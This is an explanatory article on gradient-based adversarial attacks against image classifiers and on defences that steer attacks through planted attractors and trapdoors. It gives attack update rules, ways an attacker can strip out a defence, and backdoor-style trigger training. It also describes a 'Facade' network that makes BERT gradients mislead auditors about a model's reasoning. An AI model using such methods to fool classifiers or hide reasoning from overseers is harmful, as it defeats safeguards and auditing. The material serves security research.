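# Gradient-based adversarial attacks and defences that steer them by dominating the input gradient

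## How attacks use a model's input gradients

A gradient-based adversarial attack makes a neural network misclassify an input by changing the input slightly, in a direction the attacker computes from the network's derivatives. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most research concerns images, where the change can be too small for a person to see, but attackers can also alter a harmful file until a malware detector classifies it as safe.

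Some defences leave adversarial examples in place and interfere with the search for them. The defender adds to the model a component whose gradient is much larger than the classifier's own. This condition, called gradient dominance, can redirect the attacker's search toward inputs that the defender can recognise, which is called steering. Trapdoors (patterns that the owner trains into a model) and attractors (points toward which the surrounding gradients lead) are two such designs, and both depend on what the attacker computes at each step of the search.

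### The classifier, the loss and the input gradient

An image classifier takes a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour channel, and returns a probability for each class. The network's last layer produces one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits and written Z(x), into probabilities that sum to one. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. θ stands for all the network's weights.

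A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on input x when the correct class is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

A training algorithm computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the slope of the loss with respect to every input value instead. The vector of these slopes is the input gradient, ∇ₓL. For a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, the input gradient has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries.

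Backpropagation, the procedure that computes weight gradients in training, yields the input gradient with one more multiplication. Take a network with a single hidden layer:

a = W₁x + b₁, h = ReLU(a), Z = W₂h + b₂, p = softmax(Z)

Here W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is p − e, where e is a vector with a 1 at the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by the transpose of W₂ gives the gradient with respect to h. Zeroing the entries for hidden units that ReLU set to zero then gives the gradient with respect to a. Training stops there, because that vector and x determine the gradient for W₁. The attacker also multiplies that vector by the transpose of W₁ to obtain ∇ₓL. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (Katzir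 and Elovici, 2019) also describes the attack as closely resembling ordinary training, except that the weights stay constant and the input changes.

The input gradient is useful to an attacker because it predicts what a small change will do. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, write the relation as a first-order expansion, for a change δ to the input:

L(x + δ) = L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ + o(‖δ‖)

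The dot product multiplies each input change by the corresponding slope and adds the results. The last term is an error that shrinks faster than δ does, so the prediction is accurate close to x but not guaranteed to be accurate further away.

### The sign step

To keep the change inconspicuous, an attacker limits its size to a perturbation budget, ε. The most common measure of size is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single input value. If pixel intensities range from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest levels. Other attacks limit the L₂ norm, the ordinary Euclidean distance, or the L₀ norm, the number of pixels that differ.

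Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack under an L∞ budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces each positive slope with +1 and each negative slope with −1, so every input value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The attack needs only one gradient computation.

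A linear model shows why the rule takes this form. Suppose the score is s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and the budget ε is 0.1 per coordinate. The gradient of the score is the weight vector (2, −1, 0.5), with signs (+, −, +). The sign step changes the input by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and raises the score by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. No other change within the budget raises it more, because each coordinate already contributes as much as it can. Adding 0.1 to all three coordinates would raise the score by only 0.15. For any linear model, the gain from the sign step is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

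Images are vulnerable because small changes to their many input values add up. A linear score over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image might have an average absolute weight of 0.01. With a budget of 8/255 per value, changing one value shifts the score by at most 0.01 × 8/255 on average, or about 0.0003. Changing all of them in the direction that raises the score shifts it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, which can be enough to carry an input across a decision boundary. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically changes by about 0.017. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the effect of a sign step grows in proportion to the number of input values, while the L∞ size of the change stays the same.

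For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the sign step is exactly the worst change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the step raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. The step also worked on neural networks, which are not linear. At a budget of 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered CIFAR-10 images and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels.

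Researchers disagree about how far the linear account explains these failures. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its FGSM example crosses more linear pieces than a path in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption that both ends lie on the same piece. However, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the target class's logit changes almost linearly between an image and an adversarial example made with their own attack, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can hold, since a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. Attackers can also account for the bends by recomputing the gradient along the way.

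### Repeated steps and the Carlini-Wagner objective

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small sign steps and computes a new gradient before each. The rule that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard is:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)))

The index k counts the steps, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original, and implementations also clip to the valid pixel range. A common step size is a quarter of the budget, as in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026). At that size, four steps in a constant direction reach the limit, and further steps can only alter the perturbation within that limit. Attackers often start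 from a random point in the allowed region and run the search several times.

Using more gradient steps makes the attack much stronger. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), one sign step cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 from 81.48% to 17.09%, and ten PGD steps with the same budget cut it to 2.00%. The budget was 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, so these figures are better evidence of the gap between the two attacks than of how fragile classifiers are under normal limits.

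Carlini and Wagner set no fixed budget. Their attack looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen target class t, by minimising

‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The first term is the size of the change in the norm p, and the constant c > 0 sets how much weight the search gives to fooling the classifier as against keeping the change small. The function f compares logits:

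f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

If the highest rival logit is 5 and the target's logit is 3, then f is 2, and the search lowers f by raising the target's logit or lowering the rival's. When f reaches zero, the two logits tie. The number κ ≥ 0 sets the lead over the rival that the search aims for. A tie is enough when κ = 0, and a larger κ gives a misclassification of higher confidence. For the L₂ version, Carlini and Wagner squared the norm and replaced each input value with a tanh expression that cannot leave the valid range. They tried twenty values of c by binary search, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each.

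They chose f by comparing seven candidates. The comparison is relevant to steering because the same images counted as adversarial under every objective, and only the gradients leading to them differed. With the best objective, the attack found changes about a third the size of those it found with the worst. For one of the poor candidates, which depended on the softmax probabilities, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search was therefore about a million times too large later on, and the search moved quickly toward misclassification without keeping the change small.

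### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

FGSM and PGD as written above are untargeted attacks. The attacker raises the loss for the correct class and accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t and lowers the loss for that class, so the sign of the step changes:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

Untargeted and targeted attacks can behave very differently on the same model. When a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the matching entry of p − e is only −0.001, so an untargeted attack has little signal to use. In a targeted attack, the entry for a target class with a probability near zero is close to −1. Katzir and Elovici used this asymmetry to explain why defensive distillation, an early defence that masks gradients by making them too small to use, stopped untargeted sign steps but failed against targeted ones.

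All of these rules assume white-box access, where the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can run backpropagation. An attacker with less access has to obtain gradient information indirectly. *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (Zhang, Chang and Lee, 2020) sorts these cases by what the model returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees class probabilities and compares them at nearby inputs. Estimating a single gradient for a CIFAR-10 image by testing one input value at a time would take 3,072 extra queries, so practical methods randomly change many values at once and use the difference in output. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and submits them to the real one.

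An attacker can have access to a model's weights without knowing about its defence. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, define a static attacker as one who treats the model as undefended, even if they have all its weights. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Shan and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot obtain the detector, the part of the defence that decides whether an input has been attacked. Zhang and colleagues consider attackers who have no access to the detector, attackers who can query it, and attackers who can see all its parameters.

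### How vulnerable classifiers remain

The standard countermeasure is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples. It helps but has drawbacks, and the trained networks are still much less accurate under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four adversarially trained classifiers on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255, the accuracy of the best classifier, Swin-L, fell from 79.7% to 63.9%, and that of the weakest, ResNet-101, fell from 71.0% to 46.5%. AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, reduced their accuracy to 62.3% and 42.2%.

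*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 models hardened against adversarial attacks. Under AutoAttack, the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 category averaged 53.44% accuracy, compared with 87.49% on unchanged images, and the most robust reached 75.28%. The AutoAttack figures are upper bounds on robustness, because a better attack may succeed on images where AutoAttack failed.

### Measuring detection

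A defence that steers attackers works if the detector flags the attacked inputs, even when the classifier gets them wrong, so accuracy alone is the wrong measure. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Most detectors compute a numerical score and flag inputs above a threshold, so a lower threshold raises both rates. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a false positive rate of 5% produces about 50 false alarms for every real attack.

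The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But an owner has to run the detector at one threshold, and a detector with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate at the low false positive rates that a working system needs.

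For an attacker, what counts is the undetected success rate, the share of all attempts that fool the classifier and also pass the detector:

undetected success = success rate × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate here has to be measured over the attempts that fooled the classifier. Suppose an attack fools the classifier 95% of the time and the detector catches 90% of those successes. The undetected success rate is 9.5%. If an altered attack fools the classifier only 50% of the time, but the detector catches only 20% of those successes, the undetected success rate is 40%. The altered attack is about four times as likely to get past the whole defence, even though it fools the classifier less often.

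### The attacker sees only the local slope

Each step of a gradient-based attack uses the gradient of the attack objective (the function the attacker raises or lowers) at the current point, which gives no information about the surface further away. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so an attacker who follows that first gradient can move away from some harmful changes. They also found that following the gradient usually works well enough. PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points around the same image ended at very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. But they ran those tests on networks whose gradients had not been shaped to mislead attacks.

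Zhang and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation process and change the function that the attacker optimises. If a defender adds a term to the model's output, the input gradient includes that term's gradient as well as the classifier's own. The attacker can measure only the combined gradient and uses it to choose the next step.

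## Why the larger gradient sets the direction of the search

Zhang and colleagues built their added term from a digital watermark decoder. A watermark is a message hidden in an image through slight changes to its pixels, and a decoder measures how strongly an image carries each message on a known list. A decoder suits the added term because small pixel changes can change its output sharply. The defender can also run the decoder on a suspicious image to check whether an attack has pushed the image toward one of the messages.

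### A watermark decoder added to a classifier

C denotes the classifier and W the decoder. For a task with n classes, the defender chooses n secret messages, m₁ to mₙ, each with one bit per pixel. Given an image x, the decoder returns n numbers, and the k-th, Wₖ(x), is high when x closely matches mₖ.

Zhang and colleagues tried two decoders. The spread-spectrum decoder computes a weighted squared distance between the image and the message:

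D(x, mₖ) = Σⱼ aⱼ (xⱼ − mₖⱼ)²

Here j indexes the pixels and the aⱼ are fixed weights. A decreasing function S turns the distance into a score, so shorter distances give higher scores.

The other decoder uses quantization index modulation (QIM), which places reference values, called codewords, along the intensity scale. With a step width of 3 on the 0–255 scale, the codewords are 1.5, 7.5, 13.5 and so on for a 0 bit, and 4.5, 10.5, 16.5 and so on for a 1 bit. A pixel with value 100 is 0.5 from the nearest codeword for 1 (100.5) and 2.5 from the nearest codeword for 0 (97.5). For a given message, the decoder sums these distances over all pixels and again converts the total into a score.

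The defended model outputs the normalised sum of the two components:

M(x) = (C(x) + W(x)) / |C(x) + W(x)|

The addition pairs class k with message k. An attacker who wants the model to answer "cat" raises the combined score for cat, which also raises the match with the cat message. An untargeted attacker who starts from a picture of a cat lowers both.

The detector computes W(x) separately. It flags the input if the highest score is unusually high, which suggests a targeted attack, or if the lowest is unusually low, which suggests an untargeted one. It also flags inputs whose scores vary too widely. For a flagged untargeted attack, the defender can often recover the original class by choosing the class with the lowest watermark score, because the attacker pushed that score down.

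### The definition of an attractor

Zhang and colleagues define an attractor by the direction of the gradient around it. Let L be the attack objective for class t, written here as a function that the attacker raises. A point x₀ is a μ-attractor if it has a neighbourhood, called its basin, in which every other point x satisfies

cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, t), x₀ − x) ≥ 1 − μ

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The vector x₀ − x points from the current input to the attractor. The gradient points exactly at the attractor from everywhere in the basin when μ = 0, but may be up to 37 degrees off when μ = 0.2.

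The definition depends on the attack objective. A point that attracts an attacker who raises L repels one who lowers L. Zhang and colleagues therefore want a defended model to have attractors for both L and −L, which appear as peaks and dips in the surface of each class score. They also define a version for decision-based attacks, in which the objective is the share of points near x that the model assigns to class t.

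Both decoders satisfy the definition when considered without the classifier, as a short calculation shows. For the spread-spectrum decoder with equal weights a, the gradient of the score is

∇Wₖ = 2a |S′(D)| (mₖ − x)

This vector is parallel to mₖ − x, so the cosine is 1. Message mₖ is an attractor with μ = 0, and its basin covers every input where S has a nonzero slope.

For QIM, the attractor is the nearby image in which every pixel has the value of its nearest codeword for the message. If the weights are equal, the gradient has the same size at every pixel, however far the pixel is from its codeword, so it does not point exactly at the attractor. If these distances are spread evenly between zero and the step width, the cosine between the gradient and the direction to the attractor is √3/2, about 0.87. With a step width of 3, a pixel away from the ends of the scale is at most three levels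 from the codeword it needs, so the attractor lies well within the usual perturbation budget of eight levels.

### The gradient of a sum

If we ignore the normalisation, an attacker follows the gradient of C + W, so the classifier's own gradient also affects the direction of the search. The normalisation divides all the class scores by the same positive number, which preserves their ranking but adds a term to each score's gradient.

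The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives:

∇ₓ(Cₖ + Wₖ) = ∇ₓCₖ + ∇ₓWₖ

The input gradient splits in the same way for any loss computed from the combined scores. Backpropagation computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to those scores, passes the same derivatives back through both components, and adds the results at the input.

Write c for the classifier's gradient, w for the decoder's gradient and g = c + w for the total. Suppose c has length 1, w has length r, and the two are at right angles. Then w · g = w · c + w · w = r², and the length of g is √(1 + r²). The cosine between the decoder's gradient and the total is

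cos(w, g) = r² / (r√(1 + r²)) = r / √(1 + r²)

The cosine between the classifier's gradient and the total is 1/√(1 + r²).

| Length of w relative to c (r) | Cosine of total with w | Cosine of total with c | Angle between total and w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 18° |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 6° |

A decoder gradient three times as long as the classifier's is therefore enough to determine most of the search direction, and lengthening it further changes that direction little.

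Right angles are a reasonable assumption when the components are unrelated. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size. If the gradients do have some cosine ρ with each other, the formula becomes

cos(w, g) = (r + ρ) / √(1 + r² + 2rρ)

Let r be the length of the decoder's gradient divided by the length of the classifier's. When r is greater than 1, the cosine similarity between the sum of the two gradients and the decoder's gradient is at least √(1 − 1/r²). At r = 3 this minimum is 0.94, so the decoder dominates even if the classifier's gradient points in the least favourable direction. At r = 1, opposite gradients cancel and leave no direction to follow.

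The larger gradient hinders the attack on the classifier only because the attacker's steps are limited. If an attacker moves by a fixed multiple of g, the step contains the same multiple of c as it would without the decoder, plus a large movement along w, so the classifier's score falls as fast as before. But if each step has a fixed length, or the whole change has a fixed L₂ budget, movement along w takes up most of that length or budget. At r = 10, a step along g lowers the classifier's score by a tenth as much as a step of the same length along c.

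### The condition for sign steps

FGSM and PGD under an L∞ budget keep only the sign of each gradient entry, so the relative lengths of c and w are not enough to predict which way these attacks move. At each coordinate j, the attack follows the sign of cⱼ + wⱼ, which matches the sign of wⱼ if cⱼ and wⱼ have the same sign or if |wⱼ| > |cⱼ|.

If the classifier's gradient is c = (0, 1, 1, 1) and the defence's is w = (17.3, 0, 0, 0), then w is about ten times as long as c, and the cosine between w and their sum is 0.995. An attacker who steps along the total gradient moves almost entirely along the first coordinate. A sign step moves equally far along all four coordinates, and the classifier's gradient sets the direction along three of them, so the step changes the classifier's score by as much as it would without the defence.

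A gradient spread over many coordinates works better against sign steps. If the entries of c and w are independent and normally distributed around zero, the sign of the total matches the sign of w at 75% of coordinates for r = 1, 90% for r = 3 and 97% for r = 10, compared with 50% by chance. QIM spreads its gradient because each pixel's slope depends on its weight and on which side of the codeword it lies, and does not shrink as the pixel approaches the codeword.

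### A steep slope with a small output

The defender also needs W to have little effect on ordinary predictions. A function can do both if it rises and falls quickly by small amounts. The following two-coordinate model is an illustration of this, and none of the experiments used it:

margin = 1 − x₁ − 0.1 sin(100x₂)

The margin is the correct class's lead over its rival, and the model's answer changes when the margin falls below zero. The term 1 − x₁ represents the classifier, and the ripple −0.1 sin(100x₂) represents the decoder. The attack starts at the origin, where the margin is 1.

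The ripple never changes the margin by more than 0.1, so it can alter the answer only for inputs already close to the boundary. But at the origin, its slope along x₂ has magnitude 10, compared with 1 for the classifier's slope along x₁. Here r = 10, and the cosine between the ripple's gradient and the total gradient is 0.995.

An attacker who lowers the margin in very small steps along the gradient moves almost entirely along x₂ at first. The ripple's slope shrinks as x₂ approaches π/200, or about 0.0157, and is zero there. By the time x₂ has covered 99% of that distance, x₁ has moved by only about 0.005. Once the ripple's slope is gone, only the classifier's slope remains, so the search continues along x₁ and flips the class at x₁ = 0.9, where the margin is 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.

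The decoder set the direction of the search only at the beginning, and the attack succeeded slightly sooner than it would have on the classifier alone, which changes its answer at x₁ = 1. But the attack ended with the ripple at its lowest point, which the defender can check for. The classifier alone still gives the right answer at x₁ = 0.9, with a margin of 0.1, so the defender could recover the correct class by leaving out the ripple. Zhang and colleagues do the same for inputs flagged as targeted attacks, by taking the classifier's own top class.

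A single ripple would leave an ambiguous mark, because sin(100x₂) exceeds 0.99 for about 4.5% of clean inputs if their values of x₂ are evenly spread. But an image has room for many ripples. If 3,072 coordinates each had one and their positions were independent, the average of the sines over a clean image would typically be within about 0.013 of zero. An attack that followed every ripple to its lowest point would bring the average to 1.

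More generally, a ripple of height A and frequency ω changes the output by at most A but has a slope of up to Aω. The defender can make the height as small as they like and restore the slope by raising the frequency, but the slope then reverses over shorter distances. In the example it reverses every π/100, or about 8/255, so an attacker who averages slopes over a wider area would mostly cancel it. The QIM distance is also a ripple, but with straight sides. Zhang and colleagues combined step widths of 3 and 128 to give the decoder slopes at both short and long range.

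They confirmed on images of handwritten digits that the classifier had the larger output and the decoder the larger gradient. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) produced the same combination with text in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, where they wanted to show that a developer could hide a model's reasoning from auditors. They added the output of a smaller network, which they called a Facade, to the output of classifiers based on the language model BERT. They trained the Facade to have large gradients on chosen words while giving every class about the same score. The combined model made the same predictions as the original on 99% of sentences in a sentiment task and 98% of examples in a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

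In the sentiment task, ranking words by the loss gradient at each word placed the first word highest for 8.3% of sentences in the original model and 99.5% in the combined one. Integrated gradients, which adds up the slopes along a path from a blank input to the actual sentence, ranked the first word highest for 2.2% of sentences in the original model and 2.8% in the combined one.

The difference arises because a function's slopes along a path add up to the change in its value between the two ends. A component whose value barely changes contributes little to that sum, however steep it is in between. In the ripple example, the contribution could never exceed 0.2. But the protection depends on the original model's slopes being large enough to outweigh the contribution that remains. When Wang, Tuyls and colleagues retrained the original model to have smaller gradients, integrated gradients still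 ranked the first word highest for 47.8% of sentences.

### Marking an attack and preventing one

The ripple along x₂ marks the attack without preventing it. A small alteration to the model has the opposite effect. Put the ripple on the same coordinate as the classifier's slope:

margin = 1 − x₁ − 0.1 sin(100x₁)

The attacker again starts at the origin and takes very small steps. The slope of the margin is −1 − 10 cos(100x₁), which reaches zero at x₁ = 0.0167. The search stops at this local minimum, where the margin is 0.88, so the class does not change. Inputs that fool the model still exist, the nearest at about x₁ = 0.95, but small-step descent cannot reach them from the origin. An attacker who uses larger steps or more starting points might reach them.

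A marking defence needs a detector and a rule for handling the inputs it flags. A preventing defence needs neither, but it works only until the attacker improves the search. The dip is a case of gradient masking because it makes the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their method from defences that hide the gradient, because theirs gives the attacker a smooth gradient to follow. This distinction is sound when the gradient leads to a mark, but weaker when the search gets stuck.

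The same construction produced both effects in their tests. When an attacker ran PGD without knowing about the detector, the defended CIFAR-10 model misclassified 94.6% of the attacked images, and the detector caught all of the misclassified ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, PGD fooled the defended model only 6.9% of the time, and the detector again caught every success. Without the detector, the defence would have given the CIFAR-10 model almost no protection.

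An attack also leaves a clearer mark when it has to travel farther. If the ripple example started with a margin of 0.05 instead of 1, the ripple alone would flip the class at x₂ = 0.005, halfway to its full depth. In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) examined successful attacks on a CIFAR-10 model with attractors and measured how much of the change in the original class's score came from the attractors and how much from the classifier. In most cases, nearly all of it came from the attractors. In a smaller group, the total change was slight and the classifier's share was larger, which they attributed to images that started near a decision boundary. Few attacks changed both components substantially. The paper proposes giving the attractors more weight near the boundary, where attacks are shortest.

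*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) aims to prevent score-based attacks by altering the classifier's output scores. It divides the range of the attacker's loss into intervals of width τ. As the true loss falls across an interval, the returned loss rises by λ times as much, then drops sharply at the start of the next interval. The returned loss never differs from the true one by more than (1 + λ)τ/2, but its slope within each interval has the wrong sign. Narrowing the intervals makes the difference as small as the defender likes without changing the reversed slope. An attacker who compares nearby scores would therefore conclude that a successful direction had failed.

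Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, state the aim as an optimisation problem. Let f be the lead of the top class over the runner-up in the true probabilities, and f̃ the same lead in the probabilities the model returns. The defender chooses the returned probabilities to minimise

∇ₓf · ∇ₓf̃

while keeping the top class the same and the total change to the probabilities below a fixed limit. A negative value means that the attacker's estimated gradient leads away from misclassification. In the notation used above, the total gradient opposes the classifier's when ρ < −1/r. A steep added term therefore needs only a slight tilt against the classifier. At r = 10, a cosine below −0.1 is enough.

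Javeri and colleagues also prove a theorem about how fast such an attack converges when the model returns the true score with probability p and the altered one otherwise. The theorem sets an upper limit on the average squared gradient of the true objective during the search. Without the defence, this limit shrinks toward zero as the attacker takes more steps, which guarantees progress. With opposing gradients, the limit includes an extra positive term that more steps do not remove. The attacker loses the guarantee, but the higher limit does not show that the attack is slower. Javeri and colleagues recommend letting p approach zero, but the limit then grows without bound, so it is compatible with any rate of convergence.

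### What the argument assumes

The argument so far assumes that the attacker follows the gradient of an objective computed from the combined scores. That gradient always includes W's slope. The gradient of an objective computed from the classifier's internal layers might not include it, and the gradient of a different model that the attacker trained would not.

The argument also assumes that the attack follows the local gradient in small steps. The gradient of W points to an attractor only over the distance where the ripple keeps its slope, so longer steps or averaged gradients can weaken its influence. The defender can use attractors at several scales, but a broad attractor must change the output more to produce the same slope.

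The most demanding assumption is that the attacker cannot separate W from C. In the simplest version, the two components run separately and their outputs are combined only in the final addition. Anyone with the model's code and weights can delete W, compute c alone, and attack the classifier as if it were undefended. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and try to make the components harder to separate by training them to share most of their layers.

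An attack on the separated classifier would usually succeed on the full model too, because W has little effect on the output. In the first ripple example, any point with x₁ above 1.1 has a negative margin whatever the value of x₂. An attacker can reach such a point by changing only x₁, which leaves no trace in the ripple.

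## Does a planted shortcut guarantee steering? The trapdoor theorems and a counterexample

Shan and colleagues train the trapdoor into the classifier's own weights, so the same layers handle the trapdoor and the ordinary task, and the attacker has no separate decoder to delete. But this gives the defender less control over the gradient. The slope toward a trapdoor depends on what the network learns, whereas a watermark decoder's slope is known at every point.

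### Training a trapdoor and recording its signature

The technique comes from backdoor attacks. In a typical one, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and relabels them as a chosen class. The trained model classifies normal images correctly but assigns the chosen class to almost any image with the trigger.

Shan and colleagues plant such a pattern in their own model. To protect class t, they choose a pattern δ of random pixel values and a mask m, and blend the pattern into an image x:

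x′ⱼ = (1 − mⱼ)xⱼ + mⱼδⱼ

Here j indexes the input values. The mask is zero outside a small patch and equals κ, typically 0.1, inside it. Blending a pixel of intensity 100 with a pattern value of 250 then gives 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 250 = 115. Shan and colleagues write the result as x + Δ, although the change also depends on the image.

The single-class defence used a 6-by-6 square patch in the bottom right corner, which covers 108 of the 3,072 input values in a CIFAR-10 image. If the pattern uses valid pixel values, it changes each input value by at most a tenth of the intensity range. That limit is about three times the usual attack budget of 8/255, so an attacker with that budget may reproduce only a faint version of the trapdoor.

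The training objective has two parts:

minimise over θ: ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · ℓ(t, F(x + Δ))

F is the model, ℓ is the classification loss, and y is the correct class, which differs from t. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second term rewards the answer t on the same images with the trapdoor added, and λ sets its weight. To defend every class, Shan and colleagues give each one its own pattern of five 3-by-3 squares and sum the losses. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, every trapdoor still worked on at least 97% of images. Across their four tasks, defending every class reduced accuracy on clean images by at most 1.04%.

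After training, the owner records the trapdoor's signature:

S = average of g(x + Δ) over images x from other classes

The vector g(x) contains the network's activations, or features, just before the softmax layer. When the model assigns class t to a new input, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the input's features and the signature for t, and flags the input if the similarity exceeds a threshold. For a false positive rate of 5%, the owner sets the threshold so that 95% of clean images have a similarity below it.

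Clean and trapdoored images may share many features, so even a clean image can be fairly similar to the signature, and the owner has to set the threshold from data. Shan and colleagues use a raw average, which keeps the shared features. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) isolates a trigger's effect by subtracting the average features of clean images from those of triggered images. Shan and colleagues found that signatures from most layers worked, as did a random sample of about 900 neurons.

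### What the theorems establish

Shan and colleagues call a trapdoor μ-effective if adding it to an image from another class produces the answer t with probability at least 1 − μ. Let A(x) be the altered image that an attacker computes from x. Theorem 1 has two premises: the trapdoor is μ-effective, and the attacked image has nearly the same features as the trapdoored one,

cos(g(A(x)), g(x + Δ)) ≥ σ, with σ close to 1.

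The conclusion is that the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ.

Theorem 2 covers an attacker whose images come from a different distribution than the owner's. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If this distance is at most ρ, an attack that resembles the trapdoor succeeds with probability at least 1 − (μ + ρ). With μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05, this minimum probability is 92%.

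The second guarantee weakens quickly as the distributions separate. Suppose someone could tell the attacker's images from the owner's with 90% accuracy, given equal numbers of each. The total variation distance would then be at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and the highest success rate the theorem could guarantee would be 20%, though the actual rate might be much higher.

Both theorems show that an input resembling the trapdoor will fool the classifier. The detector relies on the converse, that an input which fools the classifier will resemble the trapdoor. This does not follow, because an ordinary classifier already has adversarial examples and a planted shortcut need not remove them. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that attackers will always follow trapdoors. They rely on experiments for that claim, in which attacks followed the trapdoors at least 94% of the time.

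Their abstract makes the stronger claim that they "analytically prove that trapdoors shape the computation of adversarial attacks". *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats this claim without the limitation.

Even the claim that resemblance leads to misclassification needs a condition that the theorem leaves out. Suppose the last layer computes the score of class k as wₖ · g(x), with no constant term. Let u and v be unit vectors in the directions of the trapdoored and attacked features. Their difference has length at most √(2 − 2σ), so

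(wₜ − wₖ) · v ≥ (wₜ − wₖ) · u − ‖wₜ − wₖ‖ √(2 − 2σ)

The model assigns the attacked image to class t if the right side is positive for every rival class k. At σ = 0.99 the square root is about 0.14, so with unit-length features the trapdoor must give class t a lead of more than 0.14‖wₜ − wₖ‖. A μ-effective trapdoor can have a smaller lead, in which case σ must be closer to 1.

### From a successful trapdoor to a steep gradient

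The argument above compares two sets of features and needs no gradients. Shan and colleagues take a different route in their appendix. They start from the premise that the trapdoor succeeds with high probability. From this they infer that the gradient from x toward x + Δ "becomes the major gradient" for reaching class t. They express this as

Pr( ∂[ln g(x) − ln g(x + Δ)]/∂x ≥ η ) ≥ 1 − μ

where η is the gradient value needed to reach class t. But the premise concerns the model's answer at x + Δ, and the inequality concerns derivatives. The appendix gives no derivation of the second from the first.

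The missing step matters because a large change over a distance does not determine the slope at the start. Let h(s) be the loss for class t at the point x + sΔ, so that s = 0 is the clean image and s = 1 the trapdoored one. A targeted attacker wants to lower this loss. The total change is the sum of the slopes along the path:

h(1) − h(0) = ∫₀¹ ∇ₓL(x + sΔ) · Δ ds

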